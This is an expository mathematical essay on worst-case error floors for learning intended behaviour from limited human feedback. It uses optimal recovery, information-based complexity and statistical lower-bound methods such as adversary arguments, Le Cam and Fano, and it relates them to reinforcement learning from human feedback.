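# Unavoidable worst-case error when learning intended behaviour from limited human feedback

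## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI system that learns what people want from a limited number of human answers can be left with several possible intentions that fit every answer but imply different behaviour in cases nobody asked about. It still has to act on a single estimate. The *error floor* is the largest error that this ambiguity forces on even the best learner. The mathematics for computing it comes from optimal recovery and information-based complexity, two related branches of numerical analysis that study how well an unknown function can be reconstructed from finitely many measurements.

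### One setting and ten ratings

Consider an assistant with one adjustable setting, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how readily it acts without asking its user first. At 0 it checks every step, and at 1 it never checks. People find some settings better than others, and a function $f$ records how good each setting $x$ is. This function is the *intention* the system has to learn. Suppose that the scores of two settings never differ by more than the distance between the settings, so that moving from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the score by at most 0.1. The functions that obey this slope limit make up the *class of possible intentions*, $F$, which contains every function the learner cannot rule out before it asks a question. In *Approximation of Functions*, their survey of the field, Krieg and Ullrich (2026) work through the same problem with function values instead of ratings and a circle instead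 of the interval, which changes little.

The learner can ask people to rate any setting, and for now every rating is exact, so that a question about 0.35 returns $f(0.35)$. The number of answers it may obtain is the *query budget*, $n$. The *information map* is the rule that turns an intention into the list of answers the learner receives, here

$$N(f) = (f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

A learner asks *non-adaptive questions* if it fixes all the settings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ before it sees any answer, and *adaptive questions* if it picks each setting based on earlier answers. Adaptive questions don't help the learner in this example.

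Take ten ratings, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and suppose that setting 0.45 scores 0.60 and setting 0.55 scores 0.64. The slope limit now confines the score in between. At 0.50 the first rating allows anything from 0.55 to 0.65 and the second anything from 0.59 to 0.69, so the true score lies between 0.59 and 0.65. Repeating this for every setting, with $y_i$ for the rating of $x_i$, gives an upper and a lower curve:

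$$u(x) = \min_i \,(y_i + |x - x_i|), \qquad \ell(x) = \max_i \,(y_i - |x - x_i|).$$

The *feasible set* contains the intentions still consistent with all the answers. Here it contains every function that obeys the slope limit and stays between the two curves.

The *Chebyshev centre* is the estimate whose greatest distance to any member of that set is as small as possible, where the distance between two functions is the largest gap between them at any setting. Here it is the curve halfway between $u$ and $\ell$. Its value at 0.50 is 0.62, and the truth cannot be more than 0.03 away from it anywhere between the two rated settings. A straight line through the two ratings also obeys the slope limit, but it can be wrong by as much as 0.042.

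### The radius of information and the error floor

The halfway curve is the best response to one particular list of answers. To judge the questions themselves, one has to consider every intention that people might turn out to have. Let $\Phi$ stand for an estimator, meaning any rule that turns a list of answers into an estimated score function. The *radius of information* is

$$\operatorname{rad}(N) = \inf_{\Phi} \; \sup_{f \in F} \; \lVert f - \Phi(N(f)) \rVert .$$

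The double bars measure the distance between the true intention and the estimate. The supremum finds the intention on which a given estimator does worst, and the infimum then searches for the estimator whose worst case is mildest. The radius is therefore the smallest worst-case error that any learner can guarantee from a given set of questions. The error floor goes one step further and optimises the questions too:

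$$e_n = \inf_{N} \operatorname{rad}(N),$$

where $N$ ranges over all ways of spending a budget of $n$ questions of the permitted kind.

For ten exact ratings, the floor is 0.05. Suppose that all ten settings are rated 0. One intention that fits these ratings is the function $f_0$, where $f_0(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest rated setting. It rises away from each rated setting at the full permitted slope. Its negative, $-f_0$, also obeys the slope limit and fits the ratings. At setting 0.10, halfway between two rated settings, $f_0$ is 0.05 and $-f_0$ is −0.05, so any score the learner proposes there misses at least one of them by 0.05 or more. Krieg and Ullrich call $f_0$ a fooling function.

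The halfway curve's error is at most 0.05 for any list of answers. Its error at a setting never exceeds the distance to the nearest rated setting, and with this placement every setting is within 0.05 of a rated one. The radius is therefore exactly 0.05.

Moving the ten ratings cannot improve it. The settings within distance $r$ of a rating form a stretch of length at most $2r$, so ten ratings cover at most $20r$. If $r$ is below 0.05, that is less than the whole range, and some setting lies farther than $r$ from every rating. At that setting, the functions $f_0$ and $-f_0$ for the new placement differ by more than $2r$. This gives a floor of $1/(2 \cdot 10) = 0.05$, or $1/(2n)$ for $n$ ratings. *Learning the Maximum of a Hölder Function from Inexact Data* (Foucart, 2025) reaches the same placement for a more general problem, dividing the range into equal cells and measuring at their centres.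 Ten evenly spaced ratings that include both ends, 0 and 1, do slightly worse, with gaps of one ninth and a radius of about 0.056. Ten ratings that all lie below 0.5 leave a radius of more than 0.5, because the score at setting 1 is then almost unconstrained.

Favourable answers do not bring the worst-case error below 0.05 either. The ratings of 0.60 and 0.64 narrowed the uncertainty between their two settings to 0.03, but at setting 0 the only useful rating is the one at 0.05, and it leaves a margin of 0.05 on either side whatever the other nine ratings are. The worst-case error also falls slowly as ratings are added. Halving it takes twice as many, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 50 ratings, and 0.001 takes 500.

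The floor of 0.05 assumes that the ratings are exact and that error is measured by its largest value over all settings. If each rating may be off by as much as $\varepsilon$, Foucart's result gives a floor of $\varepsilon + 1/(2n)$, so rating errors of up to 0.02 raise it from 0.05 to 0.07. With exact ratings, averaging the error over all settings halves the floor to 0.025 in Krieg and Ullrich's formula. Someone who cares about the assistant's typical setting may prefer the average, but the largest error is more relevant for a system that will search for the highest-scoring setting, since the search may end where the error is largest.

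Neither measure averages over *intentions*, whereas machine learning usually judges a model by its average error on new examples from the same source. *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) explains that this average can't be computed without a probability distribution behind the data, so the theory uses worst-case error instead. Where a distribution is available, the average error is never larger than the worst-case error, so a learner with a low average error on fresh ratings may still have a much higher floor on its worst-case error.

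### Radius and diameter

Finding the best estimator is often difficult, whereas finding two very different intentions that give the same answers can be easy. The *diameter* of the feasible set is the greatest distance between any two of its members. Mula and Somacal (2026), in *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation*, state how it relates to the radius of the set, which is the distance from the Chebyshev centre to the farthest member:

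$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{diameter} \;\le\; \text{radius} \;\le\; \text{diameter}.$$

The left-hand inequality follows from the argument used for $f_0$ and $-f_0$, since no estimate can be closer to both of two functions than half the distance between them. The right-hand inequality holds because the learner can choose any member of the feasible set as its estimate, and no other member is farther from it than the diameter. Taking the worst list of answers on each side extends the relation to the radius of information.

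In the rating example the radius is exactly half the diameter, 0.05 against 0.10. Other sets fall in between. Three intentions that are each at distance 1 from the other two, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, have a diameter of 1 and a radius of about 0.58, and their centre is not one of the three. Mula and Somacal point out that the best estimate need not belong to the feasible set when that set is in separate pieces. The estimate with the best guarantee can therefore be a compromise that no one could have intended.

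The same reasoning gives an error bound for ordinary learners, which rarely compute a centre. Traub and Woźniakowski (1977) proved in *General Theory of Optimal Error Algorithms and Analytic Complexity* that a learner which outputs any intention consistent with the answers has a worst-case error of at most twice the radius. In the example, a learner that receives ten zeros and outputs $f_0$ when the truth is $-f_0$ has an error of 0.10, exactly twice the radius. The guarantee requires the output to belong to the class, so it does not cover a learned function that matches all ten ratings but swings wildly between them.

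### Why a floor needs a stated class

The figure of 0.05 depends on the slope limit as much as on the number of ratings. If the score may change three times as fast as the setting, the same argument gives 0.15. Under a weaker assumption, ratings may not help at all. Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski (1978), in *Optimality of Spline Algorithms*, consider a function known only to be continuous and to lie between −1 and 1. The radius is then 1 however many points the learner measures, because the score can still climb to 1 or drop to −1 between any two rated settings, however close together. The best estimate is therefore zero everywhere, whatever the ratings were.

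For the same reason, assuming only that the score varies by at most 1 in total across the range would not have been enough. Ten ratings of 0 would leave room for a narrow spike of height 1 at setting 0.10 and for its mirror image, so the floor would be 1. The slope limit connects a rated setting to its neighbours. With no restriction, the score at an unrated setting could be any number, whatever the ratings elsewhere. Foucart calls it "nonsensical" to try to estimate a function's maximum from its values at a few points without some assumption about how the function behaves between them.

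It is harder to decide which class to use. Krieg and Ullrich treat the class as what one knows before measuring, so the worst-case error over it is the best guarantee that this knowledge supports. They admit that the proper class is unclear in many applications, and human intentions are surely one of them. For example, people's approval of the assistant might drop sharply at the setting where it begins to spend money without asking. The true intention would then lie outside the class, and the error could exceed 0.05 without contradicting the theorem. If the class is instead too wide, it includes intentions that nobody holds, which makes the unavoidable error look larger than it is.

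### Missing information, computing power and poor algorithms

The infimum in the formula for the radius runs over all estimators, including ones that no computer could run, so the radius excludes error caused by slow hardware or a badly chosen model. If all ten answers are zero, even a learner with unlimited computing power cannot tell $f_0$ from $-f_0$. Suppose a real learner has a worst-case error of 0.20 after ten well-placed ratings. A better algorithm could remove up to 0.15. Removing any of the remaining 0.05 would require more answers, a more informative kind of answer, or a good reason to narrow the class.

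Limited computing power is a separate and often serious obstacle. With one setting, finding the halfway curve takes a few additions and comparisons. In problems with many dimensions the feasible set can have a complicated shape, and Mula and Somacal note that the optimal estimator is then hard to construct, although it is easy to define. *On a Gradient Approach to Chebyshev Center Problems* (2026) reports that satisfactory methods for finding Chebyshev centres have remained elusive for decades. Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski count this computation separately from the work of obtaining the answers, and observe that an optimal estimator generally needs far more computation than the measurements did. They study simpler rules that multiply each answer by a weight fixed in advance and sum the results, which takes at most $2n - 1$ operations for $n$ answers, or 19 for ten ratings. A learner's error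 may therefore stay well above its floor because reaching the floor takes too much computation, but this part of the error can shrink as computers and algorithms improve.

### How systems learn from human feedback

The assistant's learner is a simplified version of a method that developers use on large language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. First, people evaluate examples of the system's output, for instance by rating them or choosing the better of two conversations. Second, a training procedure fits a *reward function*, a numerical score that predicts these evaluations and extends them to outputs nobody has judged. Third, further training adjusts the system so that its outputs score highly on the learned reward function. Developers often repeat the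 three steps.

The concepts above fit this procedure closely. Casper and colleagues start from a person whose desires match some reward function, which is the intention. The way people respond to examples is the information map, and the learned reward function is the estimate. The error floor limits how accurate the second step can be. The third step determines the *regret*, which is the value the system loses by acting on the learned intention instead of the true one. Ratings and comparisons have different information maps. A rating of setting 0.3 returns a number, while a comparison of 0.3 with 0.7 returns only which is better, so the same budget can leave very different error floors.

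The budget is also a real constraint. Casper and colleagues list the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback among the method's fundamental limitations. For example, including long conversations makes feedback slower to collect, but leaving them out weakens training for those conversations. They also warn that it is unrealistic in several ways to assume a person has one fixed reward function. A floor computed under that assumption covers only the error from having too few answers, and flaws in the assumption can add to that error.

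### Where the theory came from

Mathematicians first solved particular cases. *A Brief History of Information-Based Complexity* (Traub, 2009), a memoir by one of the field's founders, traces this work back to a 1933 paper in which Richard von Mises found the best weights for estimating an integral from function values at fixed points. In 1950 Sergei Nikolskij allowed the points to vary too, which corresponds to moving from the radius of given questions to the floor. Traub became interested in 1959, when a colleague at Bell Laboratories asked him how to solve an equation that took a lot of computation to evaluate. He looked for a theory of optimal algorithms and found none. He then studied the information an algorithm uses rather than its internal form, because for the methods he examined the information alone determined the best possible speed of convergence.

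The name optimal recovery goes back to a 1977 survey by Charles Micchelli and Theodore Rivlin. Optimal recovery means finding the best estimate from data that one already has. In the same year, Traub and Henryk Woźniakowski defined the radius and diameter of information and proved that no algorithm can have a smaller worst-case error than the radius. Micchelli and Rivlin had a similar result for linear problems with linear measurements, but Traub and Woźniakowski's proof needs neither condition. This matters for human feedback because the answer to "which of these two is better?" is not a linear function of the scores. Traub and Woźniakowski developed the theory in a 1980 book, *A General Theory of Optimal Algorithms*, which Osborne (1984) reviewed for the American Mathematical Society. The field later took the name information-based complexity, at the suggestion of the computer scientist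 Richard Karp. Traub defines its subject as problems whose information is "partial, contaminated, and priced". Human feedback is all three, since people judge only some possible behaviours, make mistakes, and have to be paid.

Its founders nevertheless had integrals and differential equations in mind. Krieg and Ullrich mention questionnaires as one way to collect data, but their theorems are about functions, not about the people who answer them. Work applying the theory to overseeing AI systems is recent and scattered, with no established literature. Some results were proved directly about human feedback, while others come from numerical analysis, signal recovery or the study of how to elicit preferences. The floor of 0.05 belongs to the second group. It is a theorem about functions with a slope limit, applied to people by treating function values as ratings. The proof still holds under that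 reading, but the theorem does not address the empirical questions of whether people can give exact ratings and whether their approval changes as gradually as the slope limit requires.

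## How to prove that some error is unavoidable

Proving that no learner can get its error below 0.05 requires an argument that covers every possible learner, including those nobody has designed yet, whereas a single example is enough to prove that an error of 0.05 is achievable. Five methods of proof can cover every learner at once. The indistinguishable pair and the adversary argument suit exact answers, transcript counting suits questions with only a few possible answers, and the methods of Le Cam and Fano allow for answers that are sometimes wrong. All five come from numerical analysis, computer science and statistics, not from research on human feedback.

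### Two intentions that give the same answers

The argument with $f_0$ and $-f_0$ used the simplest method. For a fixed set of questions, one finds two intentions in the class that produce the same answers. Any estimate must then differ from one of them by at least half the distance between the two. The distance can measure whatever the learner has to get right, which need not be the whole score function.

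Suppose that people now rate how far a setting is from being right, from −1 for much too cautious to 1 for much too free, and that the learner only has to find the setting rated 0. It knows only that the rating rises continuously from −1 at setting 0 to 1 at setting 1. Krieg and Ullrich analyse this as the problem of finding a function's zero. Nine settings chosen in advance divide the range into ten gaps, at least one of which is at least 0.1 long. If the rating changes sign in that gap, two rising functions can agree at all nine settings and still cross zero near opposite ends of it. Any answer the learner gives could then be wrong by about half the gap, so the worst-case error with nine non-adaptive ratings is at least 0.05.

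A pair that nine particular ratings cannot distinguish gives the radius of information for those nine ratings only. A floor on the error requires such a pair for every permitted choice of questions, and here the pair depends on where the longest gap lies. An adaptive learner can narrow down the zero's location by bisection. It rates the middle setting, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats. After nine ratings, the zero lies within a stretch of length 1/512, so the midpoint of that stretch is wrong by at most 0.001. A floor of 0.05 would therefore be about fifty times too high for adaptive questions.

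### An adversary who chooses the answers

A proof that covers adaptive learners can assume that the questions are answered by an adversary who has not yet settled on an intention. The adversary answers each question so as to keep the remaining possible intentions as far apart as it can. When the learner has used up its questions, two distant intentions remain, and the adversary reveals whichever is farther from the learner's estimate. OpenDSA's *Adversarial Lower Bounds Proofs*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares this to a game of Hangman in which one player never picks a word and answers each guess so as to keep as many dictionary words as possible in play. At least one intention in the class must always fit all the adversary's answers.

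Although the adversary does not commit to an intention in advance, the argument also applies to people who answer honestly. If someone had held one of the remaining intentions from the start, their first answer would have been the same as the adversary's, so the learner would have asked the same second question, received the same second answer, and so on to the same final estimate. *Adversary Arguments* (Erickson, 2009), a set of lecture notes from the University of Illinois, states that the algorithm cannot distinguish the adversary from an honest user who chose an input in advance. Because the adversary does not need to know the questions beforehand, the bound also holds for adaptive learners.

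With the slope limit of the earlier example, the adversary answers 0 every time. Whichever ten settings the learner chooses, the functions $f_0$ and $-f_0$ for those settings fit all the answers, so the floor is still 0.05 and adaptive questions don't help in this example. *Randomized versus deterministic optimization for convex and symmetric input classes* (2026) uses the same method. It takes the points that an algorithm would use if the true function were zero, then looks for another function that is zero at all of them.

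In the search for the right setting, the adversary chooses the sign of each rating so that the longer part of the remaining stretch is still possible. The size of the rating reveals nothing more, because nothing limits how steeply the function may rise. Each answer at most halves the stretch, so at least 1/512 of the range is left after nine answers, and no learner can guarantee an error below 1/1024 of the range. Both examples assume that earlier answers fully determine the next question. If the learner also makes random choices, the intention that causes a large error may depend on those choices, and the learner's average error could be lower.

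Proofs of this kind go wrong when they assume something about how the learner works. OpenDSA illustrates this with the problem of finding the second best of several competitors. Suppose a person compares conversations two at a time, and the learner has to find the second best of eight. One method finds the best with seven comparisons, removes it, and finds the best of the remaining seven with six more, for a total of 13. A knockout tournament also finds the best with seven comparisons, but only three conversations lose directly to the winner. The second best must be one of those three, and two more comparisons identify it, for a total of nine. An adversary argument proves that nine are necessary. It would be wrong to argue that 13 are necessary because the best conversation has to be compared with every other one, since that is true of the first method but not of the tournament.

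### Counting transcripts

A *transcript* is the complete list of answers. If each question has $k$ possible answers, $n$ questions produce at most $k^n$ transcripts. This is also true of adaptive questions, because the first question is fixed and the answers so far determine each later one. If the class contains more than $k^n$ intentions, every two of which are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, then two of them must share a transcript. The learner gives the same estimate for both, so its error on at least one of them is greater than $\varepsilon$.

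A learner that must always identify the right goal among 1,000 candidates needs at least ten yes-or-no questions, because nine give only 512 possible sequences of answers, while ten give 1,024. With nine questions, it can identify at most 512 of the goals correctly, however well it chooses the questions. The count has to include every response the learner can use. If people may also reply "can't tell", each question has three possible answers, and the minimum falls from ten questions to seven.

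Counting also gives a floor on the error for the assistant with one adjustable setting. Suppose the learner knows the score at setting 0 and may ask any ten yes-or-no questions about the rest of the function. There are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ functions that have this score at 0 and either rise or fall at the full permitted slope in each of 11 equal parts of the range. In the first part where two of these functions differ, one rises by 1/11 and the other falls by 1/11, so they end it 2/11 apart. Ten answers can produce only 1,024 transcripts, so at least two of the functions share a transcript. The learner cannot tell those two apart, so its worst-case error is at least 1/11, or about 0.091. Ten exact ratings achieved 0.05. Counting alone could not have proved a floor of 0.05 for exact ratings, because each rating has infinitely many possible values.

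The count gives the minimum number of questions, and more may be needed. Ten questions identify one of 1,000 goals only if each question can divide the remaining candidates roughly in half. Lecture notes from the University of Washington contrast two cases. If the candidates are thresholds on a line, bisection needs only about as many questions as the logarithm of the number of candidates. If each question can test just one candidate, as in "is it goal 17?", finding the right one among 1,000 can take 999 questions, because an adversary can answer "no" every time and each "no" removes only one candidate.

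The bound holds in both cases because it allows for the best possible questions. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, let the learner ask any yes-or-no question. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) could apply their lower bound to learners that may only ask which of two classes an example belongs to, because that is a type of yes-or-no question.

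### Answers that are sometimes wrong

People make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can make the true intention look impossible. Two intentions may then never produce exactly the same answers, but produce similar answers with similar probabilities. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how different two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \,\ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

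The sum, over the possible answers $y$, is the average strength of the evidence for $P$ over $Q$ when the answers come from $P$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in *nats*.

Consider two opposite goals, such that the right answer to every question is "yes" under one and "no" under the other, and suppose that each answer is right with probability 0.6. "Yes" then has a probability of 0.6 under the first goal and 0.4 under the other. The divergence for one answer is

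$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.081 \text{ nats}.$$

If the errors are independent, the divergences add up, which makes 1.62 nats for 20 answers.

*Le Cam's two-point method* turns this number into a floor. It takes two intentions, treats them as equally likely, and asks how often any rule for choosing between them must fail. The answer depends on how much the two distributions of transcripts overlap. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) lists the necessary lemmas, including an inequality by Bretagnolle and Huber that bounds the overlap in terms of the divergence. Together they give

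$$\text{average chance of choosing wrongly} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\, e^{-D}.$$

For 20 answers this is $\tfrac{1}{4} e^{-1.62}$, or about 0.05. A learner's worst-case probability of choosing wrongly is at least as high as its average, so the bound holds for the worst case as well.

More answers can lower this 0.05, because independent random errors average out. If the learner takes a majority vote and breaks ties at random, its chance of choosing wrongly is 0.19 after 20 answers and about 0.02 after 100. The Chernoff bound, which limits how often a large sample strays far from its average, puts the chance below one in 20,000 after 500 answers. This requires that errors be independent and that answers be right more often than not. A person who repeats the same misunderstanding 500 times has contributed little more than one answer. If a question produces the same distribution of answers under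 both goals, its divergence is zero and repeating it doesn't help.

The same method shows how quickly averaging can work for numerical ratings. Suppose that each rating contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Take two constant score functions that differ by $d$. *Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) writes out the divergence for this kind of noise, which comes to $n d^2 / 2\sigma^2$ after $n$ ratings. Multiplying the chance of confusing the two functions by their distance gives an expected error of at least

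$$\frac{d}{4}\, e^{-n d^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

If $d$ is large, the functions are easy to tell apart, and if it is very small, confusing them does little harm. The bound is highest at $d = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where it equals about $0.15\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and 100 ratings, that is 0.003, and halving it takes four times as many ratings. But in Foucart's result, with rating errors of up to 0.02, the lower bound stayed above 0.02 however many ratings were collected. Those errors could take any values within the limit, including all in the same direction, and averaging would not remove them in that case.

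*Fano's inequality* extends the argument from two candidates to many. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, divide its use into three steps. One chooses a set of $M$ intentions that are hard to tell apart, applies the inequality, and then limits how much the answers can reveal. If the $M$ intentions are equally likely, then

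$$\text{chance of error} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln M},$$

where $I$ is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which the answers reduce the uncertainty about which intention is the true one. Choosing the set is, in Scarlett and Cevher's words, "somewhat of an art". Its members must be similar enough to produce nearly the same answers, but different enough that confusing them is a real error.

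If answers about the 1,000 goals are right only 60% of the time, each carries at most 0.020 nats of information, compared with 0.693 for an exact yes or no. To identify the right goal with a probability of 0.9, the learner then needs at least 275 answers, compared with ten exact ones. This form of Fano's inequality is useless when there are only two candidates, because its right-hand side is then never positive. Scarlett and Cevher give a stronger version for that case. For the two opposite goals and 20 answers, it gives a chance of error of at least 0.085, a stronger bound than the 0.05 from Le Cam's method.

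### Why the bounds also hold for adaptive questions

Adding up 0.081 nats per answer is simple when all questions are fixed in advance. When the questions are adaptive, the answers are no longer independent, because a mistaken early answer changes what the learner asks next. It is not obvious whether this gives the learner extra information.

Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010), in *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, solved this problem for optimisation. In their setting, an algorithm looks for the minimum of an unknown function by repeatedly choosing a point and receiving noisy information about the function there. They treat the search as a test between several candidate functions, which are far enough apart that no point is a good solution for two of them. An algorithm that reliably finds a good solution must therefore have learned which candidate is the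 true function.

They then use the *chain rule*, which splits the information in a transcript into one contribution from each step. For two intentions with transcript distributions $P$ and $Q$, the rule takes this form:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_P\big[\, D_t(\text{question}) + D_t(\text{answer}) \,\big].$$

$D_t(\text{question})$ compares how the learner would choose question $t$ under the two intentions, given the history so far, and $D_t(\text{answer})$ compares how the answer would be distributed. The learner doesn't know which intention is true, so given the same history it chooses its next question the same way under both, and the question term is zero. The total is therefore at most $n$ times the largest divergence any single question can produce. In the example with two opposite goals, no question produces more than 0.081 nats, so 20 adaptive questions leave the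 same floor of 0.05 as 20 fixed ones.

Choosing questions adaptively can still help a learner by letting it ask more of the informative ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, show how much this can help when a learner has to find out whether any of $K$ hidden bits is a 1. For example, the learner might want to know whether a user would object in any of ten situations. Suppose the user would object in none of them, and the learner asks 20 questions whose answers are right 60% of the time. However the learner spreads its questions, some situation receives at most two of them on average. If the user objected in that situation alone, the distribution of answers would diverge from the no-objection case by at most 0.16 nats, so the learner's worst-case chance of a wrong verdict is at least 0.21.

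Raginsky and Rakhlin consider an algorithm that has to find the unknown point $\theta$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$. Without noise, one query is enough, because the slope at 0 reveals $\theta$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, they compare two functions whose minima lie $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ on either side of 1/2. A point that loses less than $\varepsilon$ under one function loses more than $\varepsilon$ under the other, but each query separates the two functions by a divergence of only order $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$. The number of queries must therefore grow at least in proportion to $\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, so halving the permitted loss doubles this minimum. They also describe a more general "law of diminishing returns", in which an algorithm's queries tend to become less informative as it approaches the optimum.

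Their theorems assume that each answer depends only on the function and the current query, apart from fresh noise. People, however, get tired and remember what they said before. The chain rule still holds for them, but the limit on the divergence per answer must then hold after every possible history, which is a stronger assumption. Scarlett and Cevher also warn that candidates that are equally likely at the start may no longer be once the learner has used earlier answers to choose a question, so the information in each answer can't be calculated as if they were. The figure of 275 answers avoids this problem because it is based on the maximum information an answer could reveal under any probabilities.

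More recent work generalises the method. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) develops an interactive version of Fano's method, because the mutual information in the classical version depends on everything the algorithm does over all rounds and is therefore often difficult to analyse. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) extends the interactive version to bound the error that a learner must exceed with a given probability. At least one published bound on AI alignment, in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), also uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality and the chain rule.

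### Matching algorithms and gaps

A lower bound shows that the unavoidable error is at least a certain size, and an algorithm's guaranteed error gives an upper bound on it. If the two numbers are equal, we know the unavoidable error exactly. They were equal for the ten exact ratings, and they are equal in the search for the right setting, where bisection guarantees an error of at most 1/1024 and the adversary can force an error that large.

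For the 1,000 goals, the learner can number them from 0 to 999 and ask for each of the ten binary digits of the true goal's number. This matches the lower bound from counting, so ten is the exact minimum if any yes-or-no question is allowed. More generally, Krieg and Ullrich state that with $n$ arbitrary yes-or-no questions, the smallest achievable worst-case error equals the class's *entropy number*, the smallest radius at which $2^n$ balls cover the whole class. But hardly anyone could answer questions about the binary digits of their goal's number, and the minimum may be much higher than ten if the learner can only ask questions that people can answer.

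Often the two numbers differ, and the floor lies somewhere between them. Course slides from Texas A&M University raise the question of whether the algorithm is suboptimal or the lower bound is too weak. For the two opposite goals, the bound is too weak. Majority voting is the best possible rule there, so its error of 0.19 after 20 answers is the true minimum, while Le Cam's method gave only 0.05. The ratio between the two grows with the number of answers. After 100 answers, the true minimum is about 0.02 and the bound is 0.00008. To bring the error down to 0.05, majority voting needs between 65 and 70 answers, more than three times the 20 that the bound requires.

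A better lower bound can also close a gap without any change to the algorithm. For noisy yes-or-no questions, the best lower bounds before Zhu and colleagues fell further below the known algorithms as the answers approached either perfect reliability or pure guessing. Zhu and colleagues raised these bounds, and most now match the algorithms up to a constant factor unless the permitted chance of failure also becomes very small. The new bounds combine two terms. One usually comes from Fano's inequality and more accurately reflects how many questions are needed when answers are unreliable. The other comes from a divergence argument and better reflects how many are needed when the permitted chance of failure is very small.

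In many results, the upper and lower bounds match only up to such a constant. In Raginsky and Rakhlin's example, stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step against the noisy slope, needs a number of queries proportional to $\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, as in the lower bound. This determines how the number of queries must grow as the permitted loss shrinks, but not whether a given loss takes 100 queries or 1,000. A team that pays for each human answer would also need to know the constant.

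## Numerical ratings and the small gain from adaptive questions

With nine ratings, an adaptive learner could find the right setting about fifty times more accurately than a non-adaptive one. When the task was to learn the whole score function under the slope limit, adaptive questions didn't help. The difference is explained by a classical theorem about exact numerical answers, which shows that adaptive questions lower the worst-case error by at most a factor of 2 under certain conditions. Of these two examples, only the slope-limit one meets those conditions.

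### Linear questions

A question is *linear* if its answer for the sum of two intentions is the sum of its answers for each, and doubling an intention doubles the answer. A rating of setting 0.35 is linear, because the function $f + g$ has the value $f(0.35) + g(0.35)$ there. The average rating of several behaviours and the difference between two behaviours' scores are also linear. "Which of these two is better?" is not linear, because doubling every score leaves the answer unchanged.

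Ratings stay linear in the intention when the learner describes it by a list of weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$. The rating of behaviour $x$ is then $w_1\varphi_1(x) + \dots + w_d\varphi_d(x)$, where the features $\varphi_i$ measure things like politeness or speed.

The theorem also has two conditions on the class of possible intentions. A class is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. It is *symmetric* if it contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. The slope-limited functions have both properties. Write $e_n^{\text{non}}$ for the error floor with $n$ non-adaptive questions and $e_n^{\text{ada}}$ for the floor with $n$ adaptive ones. For linear questions and a convex, symmetric class, Krieg and Ullrich state that

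$$e_n^{\text{ada}} \;\le\; e_n^{\text{non}} \;\le\; 2\, e_n^{\text{ada}}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because an adaptive learner can ignore the answers when it picks its questions. Heinrich (2024), in *Randomized Complexity of Mean Computation and the Adaption Problem*, credits the right-hand inequality to two works from 1980, one by Gal and Micchelli and one by Traub and Woźniakowski.

### The proof

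Any adaptive learner that asks $n$ questions and has a worst-case error of $e$ gives us a set of non-adaptive questions. These are the questions $L_1, \dots, L_n$ that the learner asks when every answer is 0.

Let $h$ be an intention in the class for which all $n$ answers on the list are 0. If $h$ is the true intention, the adaptive learner receives only zeros, so it asks exactly the listed questions. The class also contains $-h$, by symmetry, and the answers for $-h$ are also zeros, because the questions are linear. The learner therefore cannot distinguish $h$ from $-h$. They are $2\lVert h \rVert$ apart, so its error on at least one of them is at least $\lVert h \rVert$. Since its error is never more than $e$, $\lVert h \rVert \le e$.

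Suppose a non-adaptive learner asks the listed questions, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two intentions that fit the answers it receives, whatever they are. The class is symmetric, so it contains $-f_2$. It is also convex, so it contains $h = \tfrac12(f_1 - f_2)$, the midpoint of $f_1$ and $-f_2$. Since $f_1$ and $f_2$ give the same answers, every answer for $h$ is 0. So $h$ is at most $e$ in size, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are at most $2e$ apart. If the learner outputs any intention that fits its answers, its error is therefore at most $2e$.

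The factor of 2 enters only in this last step, where the learner picks any consistent intention instead of the centre of the feasible set. Krieg and Ullrich list cases in which the factor disappears. In one, the target is a single number, such as the score of one behaviour. In another, error is measured as it has been so far, by the largest error over all settings, which is why adaptive questions gained nothing under the slope limit. Adaptive questions can be slightly better under other measures of error, and Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2024) cite an example in *On the Power of Adaption and Randomization*.

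The theorem compares worst cases for the same number of questions, but an adaptive learner can still save questions when the answers are favourable. Suppose setting 0 scores 0 and setting 1 scores 1. Under the slope limit, the score must then rise at the maximum slope between them, so two ratings determine the whole function. An adaptive learner can stop there, while a learner committed to ten ratings must still collect eight more. The factor of 2 also applies to the error, not the number of questions. If the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, halving it takes four times as many questions.

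Krieg and Ullrich conclude that if adaptive methods clearly do better in some application, a convex and symmetric class with linear questions is not a good model of that application.

### What happens without linear answers

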